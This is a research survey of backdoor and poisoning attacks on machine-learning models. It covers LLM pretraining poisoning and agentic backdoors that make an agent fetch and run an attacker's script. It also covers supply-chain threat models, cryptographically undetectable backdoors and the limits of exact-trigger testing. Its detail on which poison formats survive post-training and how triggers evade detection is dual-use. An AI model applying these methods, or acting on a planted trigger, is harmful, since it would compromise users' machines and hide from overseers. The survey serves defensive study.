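A backdoor planted during pretraining is of little use to an attacker if the months of further work on the model erase it. Early results were mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, post-training removed only one of the planted behaviours, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text and found that a backdoor that switched its output to German faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

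Souly and colleagues then simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples cut it sharply, to below 30%. This test favoured the defender because the training targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has taught the model can't choose the examples so well. The researchers say they did not assess realistic post-training, and the models trained on the 250 gibberish documents received no post-training.

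Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They turned each model into an agent, a program that carries out a user's requests by running commands on the user's computer. Post-training used clean data and had three stages: imitation of good examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

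One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which might turn up in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agent had 32 tries at each prompt. It ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with such a path and on 10.5% of prompts with the rare string.

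Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who can wait, but it inflates the rates, which were 50.9% and 1.8% on a single try. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and agents trained on clean data never did. The poison did not lower the poisoned agents' scores on ordinary tasks. The path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poison, at nearly the same rate as on those that were.

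Whether the backdoor survived post-training depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a manual or a forum answer. Post-training removed nearly all of what the imitation conversations had taught, leaving 3.2% for the path trigger and nothing for the rare string, again at best of 32. The figures of 92.7% and 10.5% come from the prose documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for. This is a guess, though it fits the results. Plain prose is also harder to filter out than a fake transcript, which makes the more persistent attack harder to defend against.

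The backdoor grew stronger with model size. With the path trigger, the best-of-32 rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Repeated runs differed widely (from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model), so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its slope.

Hu and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus, because every model trained on a corpus of the same size. It does bear on whether complicated behaviours need more poison than gibberish. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus meant using about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, measured at best-of-32 in a single run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens,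 slightly more than the 420,000 that had fully backdoored a model three times the size.

The comparison is rough because one group measured before post-training and the other after it, and the triggers and behaviours also differed. Still, it suggests that a backdoor that runs commands and survives post-training requires much more poison than one that produces gibberish. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to comment on nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a corpus.

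### The record of real cases

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider used public data to plant a trigger-based backdoor in a deployed model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset, and in all the later studies, researchers planted the backdoors themselves in models they controlled.

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for websites that had changed both owner and pictures since the datasets were published. In the smaller dataset they found one match, which belonged to a company that buys expired domain names and shows advertisements on them. In LAION-400M, about three-quarters of the websites hosted at least one altered picture. These were too many to inspect, so they examined a few thousand and found nothing malicious. This is weak evidence that no such attacks have happened, because the search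 covered only two datasets and one method of attack, and a planted backdoor would be hard to notice.

People publish large amounts of propaganda online, and some of it may well end up in training data and bias what a model says. Unlike a backdoor, this bias has no trigger. It affects the answers given to everyone who asks about the subject, so a tester can find it by asking too. Graf and colleagues studied this kind of attack by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the effect shrank to under three percentage points, and proportionally more of it survived in the smaller models. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their triggered command survived best in the largest model, so how long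 a planted bias lasts is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

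## Data vendors, outsourced training and downloaded models

A developer who buys data or downloads a model deliberately adds a supplier's work to the system, so a malicious supplier doesn't face the filters that a poisoned web page must pass to enter a training set. An honest supplier can also pass on poisoned data or models unknowingly, since an employee or an intruder may tamper with its files. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, considers an attacker who can't alter the training records but can tamper with the environment where they are collected.

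*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the risks by whether the developer gets a dataset, a training service or a finished model from outside. With each step from dataset to finished model, the attacker has more control and the developer has less. The table follows this division and adds what each supplier is likely to know about the final system. An adapter, in the last column, is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves.

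| | Data or labelling vendor | Firm that trains the model for a client | Publisher of ready-made models or adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | Controls the ones it supplies; a pure labelling firm controls only the labels | Can alter the client's data during training | Controls its own training data, but not data the buyer adds later |
| Objective and settings | No control | Full control in practice, whatever the client specified | Full control until release |
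| Weights | Influences them only through the data | Sets them, within the client's architecture | Sets them, and usually chooses the architecture |
| Knowledge of the final system | The task and the classes, but often not the architecture or loss function | Architecture, task and training data, but not the client's private test set | Its own model, but often not the buyer's task, data or further training |
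| What the buyer can inspect | Every example, including the poisoned ones | The weights and the model's answers, but not what happened in training | The weights if the publisher supplies them, otherwise only the answers |

A supplier who offers a trained model for download controls its weights but may know little about how the user will adapt it. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on US road signs, then adapted it to Swedish ones, as a user who had downloaded it might. With the trigger present, the adapted network's accuracy fell by 25% on average. The attacker can't easily aim for a particular class, because the user chooses the new classes, so the researchers required only that the network classify triggered signs differently from an honestly trained model.

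*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* assumes that a data vendor can change the dataset in any way but knows neither the model's architecture nor its loss function. The vendor can still carry out a basic attack that uses a sticker as the trigger, since, as Cinà and colleagues point out, this requires virtually no knowledge of the target model. A firm that only labels pictures can't add stickers to them, but it could mislabel pictures that already share some feature, such as graffiti on a sign, to make that feature the trigger.

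Buyers also differ in the evidence they have. The buyer of a poisoned dataset has examples containing the trigger, but may have none known to be clean and no reason to suspect poisoning. The buyer of a backdoored model may have clean examples of their own, but has not received any containing the trigger. Li and colleagues argue that defences designed for model buyers also work for dataset buyers, who can do everything model buyers can and more. Dataset buyers do have more control, but some defences repair a model using a small set of clean examples, which a dataset buyer may not have.

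A downloaded model often comes with files besides its weights that also need checking. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads an open language model, alters the bundled template that formats a user's messages before the model processes them, and republishes the model. The attack doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor isn't learned in training and inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal it. Someone who downloads the model can compare its template with the original developer's version.

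### Poisoning the data and running the training

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, reduce these situations to two threat models. Under data poisoning, the attacker can change only the training data. Under outsourced training, the attacker runs the whole training process however they like, and the client can't audit it. A data vendor therefore fits the data-poisoning model, as does the buyer of a lapsed web domain, though the vendor has better access. A training firm or a model publisher fits the outsourced-training model.

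A general formula from Li and colleagues makes the difference clearer. The attacker looks for a trigger t and weights w that make the following sum as small as possible:

R_s + λ₁ · R_b + λ₂ · R_p

In effect, R_s is 1 minus clean accuracy, R_b is 1 minus ASR, and R_p is the share of poisoned inputs that a person or program would notice. The attacker gives weight λ₁ to success and λ₂ to stealth.

A poison-only attacker chooses t and the examples that carry it, but doesn't control the buyer's training, which sets w. A training-controlling attacker can adjust t and w together, for instance by making the trigger fainter and training the network until it responds again. This attacker can also measure clean accuracy and ASR on the finished model and start over if either is too low, so the client sees only the version that passed.

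A data vendor can't run that check, but can approximate it. Cinà and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the attacker collects data similar to the victim's, trains a surrogate model on it, designs the poison against the surrogate and then uses it on the real target. Success on the surrogate suggests the poison will work on the target but doesn't guarantee it, since the buyer may use a different architecture, mix in other data or train for longer.

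*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, concludes that outsourced training gives the attacker the most robust control of the trigger and the highest attack success rate. Where data poisoning alone already brings that rate close to 100%, controlling the training can't raise it much. An attacker who controls the training probably benefits more from having more choice of trigger. Dunnett and colleagues sort nine well-known attacks on image classifiers by threat model: five need only data poisoning, and four need control of the training. All four attacks that need control of the training vary the trigger from image to image, but only one of the five data-poisoning attacks does.

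Dunnett and colleagues class the BadNets attack as data poisoning, even though Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the training. This inconsistency gives buyers more reason to check which threat model a defence was tested under, because a defence that works against poisoned data may never have been tested against an attacker who also controlled the training.

In the outsourced-training scenario of Gu and colleagues, the returned network has to meet an accuracy threshold, which the client may base on experience, a contract or a simpler model trained in-house. The client also fixes the architecture, which constrains the attacker more because they can't add a second network to detect the trigger. They have to find weights that make the client's own network both perform its intended task and respond to the trigger.

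Gu and colleagues define the trigger as a function P that assigns 1 to every input that should set off the backdoor and 0 to every other input. P could pick out one yellow square in one position, or any yellow object anywhere on a sign. Most of their measurements used the same pattern in training and at test time, so they cover few of the triggers this definition allows.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues prove

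*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show that, for some models, no practical test would catch a dishonest trainer. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few unimportant digits, and it could sell this as a service.

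Formally, the dishonest firm has two procedures. One produces a model h̃ together with a key, and the other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test A can tell h̃ from a model h that honest training would have produced:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

For example, A might output 1 to classify a model as backdoored. The number n is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. "Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some power of n. The property is called black-box undetectability if the test can only submit inputs and receive outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it must hold even when the test also has access to the model's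 weights.

Their first construction can plant a backdoor in any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model treats each input as three parts: a message w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and some bits σ that might be a signature. It then answers

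h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

In the loan example, σ could sit in the least significant digits of the application. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature there, so the backdoored model behaves like the original on everything the bank is likely to try. The attacker changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

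This backdoor has no fixed trigger. A valid signature depends on the rest of the application, so copying the altered digits from one application to another doesn't activate the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help someone make a new one, a property they call non-replicability. A tester who obtained such inputs could still use them to confirm that the backdoor exists.

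Someone who examines the network's structure may recognise the signature checker it contains. A client who specified the architecture, as in the scenario of Gu and colleagues, might notice the extra parts at once. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, which could run alongside a large model with little overhead. They don't prove that an inspector would miss the checker.

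Their second construction achieves white-box undetectability, but only for a narrow class of models. These have a single hidden layer whose weights g_i and offsets b_i are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the output weights w_i:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

Here ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g_i and x. An honest trainer draws each g_i from a standard normal distribution. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the sum and the answer. The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and the agreed training algorithm unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers.

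Even a client with the training data, the weights and the random numbers can't efficiently detect this backdoor if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Codes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same assumption. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint sparse pattern in random data. Both backdoors lack the non-replicability of the signature method. In the cosine version, the attacker adds the same key to every input to trigger the backdoor, so an observer who worked out the key from one triggered input could use it on any other input.

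### What the theorems leave out

Goldwasser and colleagues' summary of their results, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, is broader than what they prove. Their white-box proofs don't cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes the random starting weights in every layer. They say it is an open question whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive that training.

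The theorems also concern an attacker who controls the training, so they do not guarantee that a data vendor's poisoning would stay hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because some known defences can detect the statistical traces it leaves. An attacker who can only poison the data also does not control the random numbers that the cosine construction depends on.

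*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines white-box undetectability with non-replicability and extends the idea to language models. Its proof assumes that the honest procedure also ends by obfuscating the model, which means rewriting it to hide how it works without changing its answers. The proof therefore doesn't cover a buyer who expects ordinary weights. It also relies on a very powerful form of obfuscation, and whether weaker cryptographic tools would be enough is an open question.

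A client can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, by averaging the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each input. This prevents small changes to the input from reversing the answer, but only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a bigger change, and too much noise spoils the answers to ordinary inputs. The client could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training algorithm. Because of the cosine construction, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the client would have to supply them. Such a proof is less helpful to a client who hired the firm for its expertise and can't specify the right algorithm.

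Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training, a simpler remedy, can fail in theory, because any network can be rewritten so that its answers stay the same and the usual training method has no effect on it. In practice, a buyer who fine-tuned such a model for a new task would see no change and have good reason to investigate.

### How firms get their data and models

These threat models matter only if firms give suppliers this kind of access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. Nearly half (48.1%) said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. But 71.6% said outsiders couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said outsiders could. A backdoor attacker also has to get triggered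 inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% reported outside access to both the training data and the model.

The low figures for data access understate the exposure to suppliers. The survey asked about access for third parties or the general public, and a respondent who bought labels from a contractor could reasonably have answered that outsiders had none. More than 40% of respondents who kept their training data closed still took some of it from public sources. Respondents with more AI knowledge relied somewhat less on public data, but knowledge of security made no measurable difference. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and respondents could report only the access they knew about.

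Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier survey, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents took that proportion of their data from public sources; most took either much more or very little. The criticism of those experiments is fair, but it doesn't make the firms safe, because Turner and colleagues and Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with far smaller shares of the training data.

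Reliance on downloaded models is the better-supported concern, and newer evidence also supports it. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) counted 505,277 active language models at the end of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In February 2026 they found 169,314 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that loaded models from Hugging Face. They then surveyed 50 people who publish such models and 95 who use them.

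When asked what was critical in choosing a model, 40.3% of the users named its size and 37.5% its documentation. Only 25.0% named disclosure of its base model, and 12.5% named publication by a known organisation. Of the users, 31.4% traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Ancestry matters because a backdoor in a base model may survive in models derived from it, and a user who checks only the last publisher would not learn where the backdoor came from. Only about 5% of invited users took part, so the percentages are rough. The survey also recruited people who already reused models, so it can't show how common reuse is across industry.

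Asking a supplier about its data may not help much. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI vendors tell public-sector buyers, quotes a seller of software that detects objects in city streets. When asked about its training data, the company said its staff had curated proprietary datasets from in-house and commercial sources, using proprietary methods that exceeded industry standards. A buyer can't tell from this who supplied or labelled the pictures.

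*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on an industry meeting about software supply chains, lists as new the idea that companies should track datasets, models and fine-tuning pipelines as they already track software components. They would record each data source and a cryptographic hash of each file. If the supplier poisoned a file before hashing it, the hash would not reveal the poisoning.

### What official guidance asks of buyers

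Official guidance concentrates on where data comes from and on general security. In 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a data security sheet with American and foreign partners for federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies. Its advice, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, includes verifying the origin of data during collection and running quality controls. These steps make tampering by outsiders harder but do little against a vendor who is the true source of the data and has poisoned a small, carefully chosen part of it.

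NIST's 2025 taxonomy catalogues attacks and known defences but doesn't set purchasing rules. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems to take measures, "where appropriate", against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components, including those from suppliers. Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification crucial because outsiders' access varies so much between systems that not every attack is possible on every system. The wording also leaves providers to judge which attacks are plausible, and many know little about where their models came from.

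### Testing without the trigger

A buyer who follows all of this guidance still doesn't know what the trigger is. The attacker does, and after delivery is free to use a different version of it. A smaller sticker might attract less attention on a real road, or the buyer might have learned to recognise the old one. If 𝒯 is the set of triggers the attacker could use, including the training trigger T, then the attacker's best result is

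max ASR(T′) over all T′ in 𝒯 ≥ ASR(T)

An exact-trigger test measures the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the ASR the attacker can achieve. The attacker's best ASR may be much higher, especially if a defence has lowered the ASR only for T.

How easily an attacker can find a better version of the trigger depends on their role. A firm that trained the model can keep an exact copy and privately test any number of variants on it. A publisher has the original weights but not the buyer's fine-tuned weights. A data vendor has only a surrogate model and whatever it can learn by sending inputs to the deployed system.

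The model also has to respond to the changed trigger. In the signature construction, changing one bit of a valid signature almost certainly makes it invalid, although Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor more tolerant of such changes. A backdoor learned from poisoned pictures has no written rule for which triggers work, so a tester has to try other triggers.

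## Tests that reuse the trigger seen in training

Most papers measure a backdoor with the same trigger that planted it. A researcher chooses a trigger function T and a target class, poisons some training images and trains a network. They then run an exact-trigger test, applying the same T to test images that the network has never seen, and report the ASR next to the clean accuracy.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* writes a triggered image as T(x; τ), where τ stands for the trigger's settings, such as its position, content and opacity. Under this notation, researchers could poison with one setting and test with another, but they rarely do. *BackdoorBench* describes identical triggers in training and testing as the common assumption for most data-poisoning attacks.

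### Benchmark practice

*BackdoorBench*, a shared codebase with 20 attacks and 32 defences, is an example of this convention. It evaluates 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across five poisoning rates, four network architectures and four datasets. To add a new data-poisoning trigger, a user supplies one function that adds the trigger to an image, and the software picks the training images to poison and relabels them.

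Besides ASR and clean accuracy, the benchmark reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly. This metric helps identify defences that only replace one wrong answer with another. If a defence lowers the ASR from 99% to 5% but robust accuracy reaches only 40%, the network still misclassifies most triggered images.

In one analysis, the benchmark departed from the convention by changing the trigger's position or strength between training and testing for three attacks. The attack success rate varied widely. This analysis is separate from the main comparison of attacks and defences.

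TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, instead tests software that detects backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the programme's evaluation team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and had outside teams write the detectors. Leaderboards rank the detectors, in some rounds by the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A high score on this measure does not show how a backdoor responds to a changed trigger.

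The TrojAI team designed many of its backdoors to work only under specific conditions. A coloured polygon might work only on one class of traffic sign, only in one part of the picture, or only in red. To teach the network such a condition, the team also put polygons that didn't meet it on some training images and kept the correct labels. A network that reacted to any polygon would get those images wrong, so training pushed it towards the narrower rule.

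A narrow backdoor can have a low ASR even when the test uses the same trigger as training. The ten-class test set in the earlier invented example has 9,000 images outside the target class. A backdoor that works perfectly, but only on one source class of 1,000 images, has an ASR of 1,000 / 9,000, or 11%. To see that it works, a researcher has to compute the ASR on that source class alone.

TrojAI's text triggers were fixed words or phrases. In one round with language models, the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" was easy to find because a poisoned model would complete the phrase after seeing "mercury". The team then switched to a subtler behaviour, in which the model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a made-up product. The models invented advertisements that weren't in their training data, so the planted behaviour had generalised, but the trigger was still a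 verbatim word or phrase.

### What a 99% score leaves open

Suppose that a trigger "works" on a network f if it gets the attacker's output on at least 90% of images. The triggers that work then form a set:

A(f) = { T′ : ASR(f, T′) ≥ 0.9 }

An exact-trigger test with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% shows that the training trigger T activates the backdoor. It does not show whether any other triggers also activate it, or which ones.

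Imagine two sign classifiers that both learned from stop signs with the same yellow square. One has memorised the pattern and responds only to a square of that colour and size in the same place. The other has learned a much broader rule, under which any bright patch on a sign means "speed limit". Both have an ASR of 99% and a clean accuracy of 93%. If a tester now sticks an orange circle on each stop sign, the first network might misread 2% of them and the second 96%. (All of these figures are invented.)

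The broad backdoor gives the attacker more freedom, since almost any sticker will trigger it, but it is harder to keep secret because ordinary stickers will trigger it too. Clean accuracy reveals this only if the test set has enough signs with stickers on them. If 20 of 10,000 test pictures do, and the network gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy drops by 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

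Both rules fit the poisoned pictures, and both fit the clean ones too if few of these have stickers. To separate the rules, the training set would need near misses, such as stop signs that have an orange circle but are still labelled "stop". TrojAI's non-working triggers served this purpose. The basic attack has no such examples, so the outcome depends on which rule the network learns more easily, and that may differ between architectures or even training runs.

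For object detectors, a 99% ASR can be ambiguous even when the test uses the training trigger. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and it sometimes labels the same object twice. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that the usual ASR counts an attack as successful if the target label appears, whether or not the correct label is still there. They tested an older attack, BadDet, on everyday photographs. With one detector its ASR was 99.5%, but the detector still found the original class for 75.9% of the triggered objects. Their own attack had nearly the same ASR, 99.3%, but left the original class in place for only 2.8%.

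### The case for keeping the trigger fixed

Researchers have good reasons to test with the exact trigger. It is reproducible, because T is usually an image file or a few lines of code that any laboratory can use. If two architectures are trained and tested with the same trigger, a difference in their ASR can't be due to an easier trigger for one of them. Tests with changed triggers lose some of this clarity, because researchers have to decide which changes to include and could pick the ones that suit their argument.

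Testing with the exact trigger is also realistic when the attacker controls the input. An attacker can choose every character of a typed prompt, or every pixel of a picture uploaded to a website, at least until the site compresses it. Such an attacker doesn't need variants of the trigger, so if the training trigger works 99% of the time, the model is dangerous however it responds to other triggers.

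This defence is convincing for digital attacks but not for a sticker in front of a camera, because distance, angle and light change how the sticker looks to the network. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors to overlook traffic signs marked with a digitally added blue square. One detector missed 93.8% of the signs in test images with digital squares, but only 59.6% in photographs of signs with real squares. The photographs came from a separate dataset, so the change of trigger may not explain the whole drop.

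### Triggers made for each image

Some attacks use a different trigger for every picture to evade defences. Many defences reconstruct a suspected trigger and check whether it works on a range of clean images, and this check fails if each trigger works on only one image. The triggers were not varied to answer the objection that exact-trigger tests are too narrow, though they may seem to at first.

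Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, built such an attack with a second network, the generator g. It takes an image x and produces a pattern for that image. A mask m then determines, pixel by pixel, how much of the pattern replaces the original:

triggered image = x · (1 − m) + g(x) · m

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, so the attack requires control of training. Each time an image x comes up in training, the program picks one of three tasks at random. In 80% of cases, it trains the classifier to give the right label for the plain image. In 10%, it adds the trigger that the generator made for x and trains the classifier to give the target class. In the other 10%, it adds a trigger that the generator made for a different image x′ and trains the classifier to still give the right label for x.

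Left to itself, the generator would drift towards one trigger for all images, which is the easiest solution. Nguyen and Tran prevented this with an extra term in the loss:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The term divides the difference between the two images by the difference between their triggers. It becomes very large when different images get nearly the same trigger, so training makes the triggers differ more.

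The cross-trigger test repeats the third task on new images. A tester puts the trigger made for one test image on another and checks whether the classifier still gives the second image its correct label. These were the results on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and traffic signs (GTSRB):

| Dataset | Accuracy without a trigger | ASR with the image's own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
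|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

A borrowed trigger usually fails, as intended. It still lowers accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, and the published figures don't show whether the extra mistakes went to the target class. Even if all of them did, a borrowed trigger would have worked on at most about 12% of the CIFAR-10 images.

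The classifier was trained throughout to reject borrowed triggers, so their failure isn't a natural property of triggers that vary. The cross-trigger test measures whether this training carries over to unseen images, and it mostly does.

The attack success rate (ASR) column is easier to misread, because the test triggers come from the same generator as the training triggers. That generator, g, was trained together with the classifier. It produced g(x₁), g(x₂) and so on for the training images, and it produces g(x) for each new test image x of the same sort. Nguyen and Tran emphasise that the classifier recognises new patterns on new images, and they call this generalisation. In one sense it is, since the classifier can't have memorised a list of patterns, but the test still reuses the exact generator from training.

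Testing a real trigger shift would require triggers that do not come from g. One could train a second generator g′ from a different random start and try its patterns on the first classifier, or have someone imitate g after seeing a few of its outputs. The ASR in the table does not show whether either kind of trigger would work. Nguyen and Tran do report that their backdoor survives some smoothing of the image and a reduction in its number of colours, so it tolerates at least small departures from the generator's exact output.

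A year later, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues varied the trigger from image to image using a poison-only attacker, who does not control training. The attack borrows a technique from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and hides the string in the image as noise too faint for a person to notice. A decoder network learns alongside it to read the string back, which forces the encoder to keep the string recoverable.

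The attacker runs some training images through the encoder, gives them the target label and hands over the dataset. In the main experiments this was 10% of the images. The victim trains an ordinary classifier on them. To use the backdoor later, the attacker runs a new picture through the same encoder. Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if no two images have the same trigger:

trigger(x_i) ≠ trigger(x_j) whenever x_i ≠ x_j

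This requirement is weaker than Nguyen and Tran's because it allows one image's trigger to work on another, as long as the triggers differ.

The noise differs from image to image, but the encoder stays the same, as does the string for a given target. Li and colleagues describe the classifier as learning to link the string to the target label, but it might instead have learned to detect a trace that the encoder leaves in every image, whatever the string. Either would produce a high ASR when the test images use the same encoder and string. Telling them apart would require hiding a different string with the same encoder, or the same string with a different encoder.

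### Training a new model or testing an old one

Papers often report that an attack works with several triggers. The researchers may have trained a separate network for each trigger and tested it only with that trigger, or trained one network and tested it with all of them. If f_T is the network trained with trigger T, the first procedure measures ASR(f_T, T) and ASR(f_T′, T′), while the second measures ASR(f_T, T′). Only the second tests whether the backdoor responds to a trigger other than the one used in training. The first shows that the attacker could choose the trigger freely before training.

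The colour comparison in *BadDet+* could easily be mistaken for a test of whether a detector trained on one trigger responds to another. Dunnett and colleagues replaced their usual blue square with green, red, yellow and multicoloured ones and found that the trigger's appearance made little difference. They don't say whether they trained new detectors for this, but they must have, because the detectors' accuracy on clean pictures also changed. Clean pictures contain no trigger, so the colour used at test time can't affect that accuracy. For one detector it was 55.9 with the blue trigger, 55.1 with green, 53.0 with red and 54.4 with yellow.

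Arranged as a grid, the results for the attack that changes a sign's label fill only the diagonal:

| Trigger in training | Tested with blue | Tested with green | Tested with red | Tested with yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 93.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Green | not reported | 98.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Red | not reported | not reported | 97.2% | not reported |
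| Yellow | not reported | not reported | not reported | 97.5% |

An attacker can evidently plant this backdoor with a square of any of these colours. But the diagonal covers only tests that reuse the training colour, so it can't be used to predict what happens if the attacker plants the backdoor with a blue square and then uses a green sticker. The success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

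Elsewhere in the paper, Dunnett and colleagues do test with a trigger that differs from the one used in training. They change the trigger's size for detectors that a different attack had already poisoned, and the ASR falls by more than a third. The separate analysis in *BackdoorBench* also tests every pairing of training and test values, for both position and strength. Once the networks are trained, this takes little computation, because adding a test value requires only more testing, not another training run as a new training value would.

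### Explanation methods scored against the trigger

Some work on explaining image classifiers also assumes that only the original trigger works. Explanation methods for these classifiers often produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the network's answer. Such maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the network used.

Backdoors seemed to offer a way round this. In a method from 2021, researchers plant a backdoor with a small patch as the trigger and apply an explanation method to triggered pictures. The patch caused the answer, so a good map ought to highlight it. The score is the overlap between the highlighted region S and the patch M, called intersection over union:

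IOU = (pixels in both S and M) / (pixels in S or M or both)

An IOU of 1 means that the two regions coincide, and 0 that they don't touch.

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, object that the network may not have learned the whole patch. Suppose the trigger is a square of nine pixels but the network responds to only three of them. A perfect explanation method that has to highlight nine pixels would mark those three and six others elsewhere in the picture, for an IOU of 3 / 15 = 0.2. A worse method that highlights any conspicuous square would score 1, so the benchmark would rank it above the perfect one.

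The researchers took networks whose trigger was a white square and searched for alternative triggers, meaning patterns unlike the original that produce the same output. They ran the search 1,000 times from random starting points. Many of the patterns they found were far from the original square and produced the target class more reliably than the square did.

Some of these patterns may be adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses the network would have even without the backdoor. Reese and colleagues had the same difficulty in TrojAI, where a patch that caused strong misclassification could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example. They tried to make their models robust to adversarial examples so that they could tell the two apart. The search therefore shows that patterns other than the original square can produce the target class, but it is weaker evidence that the planted rule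 itself is broad.

The scores of explanation methods change with the trigger pattern. Ya and colleagues compared seven methods on each dataset, using the original triggers and then three of the synthesised ones. On CIFAR-10, LIME had an intersection over union (IOU) of at least 0.96 with every original trigger and at most 0.31 with the synthesised ones. On traffic signs, LIME fell from an average rank of 1.25 to 3.00, while feature ablation rose from 2.75 to 1.33. The exact ranks are not very reliable with so few triggers and 100 test images, but the drop in LIME's IOU is too large to be noise.

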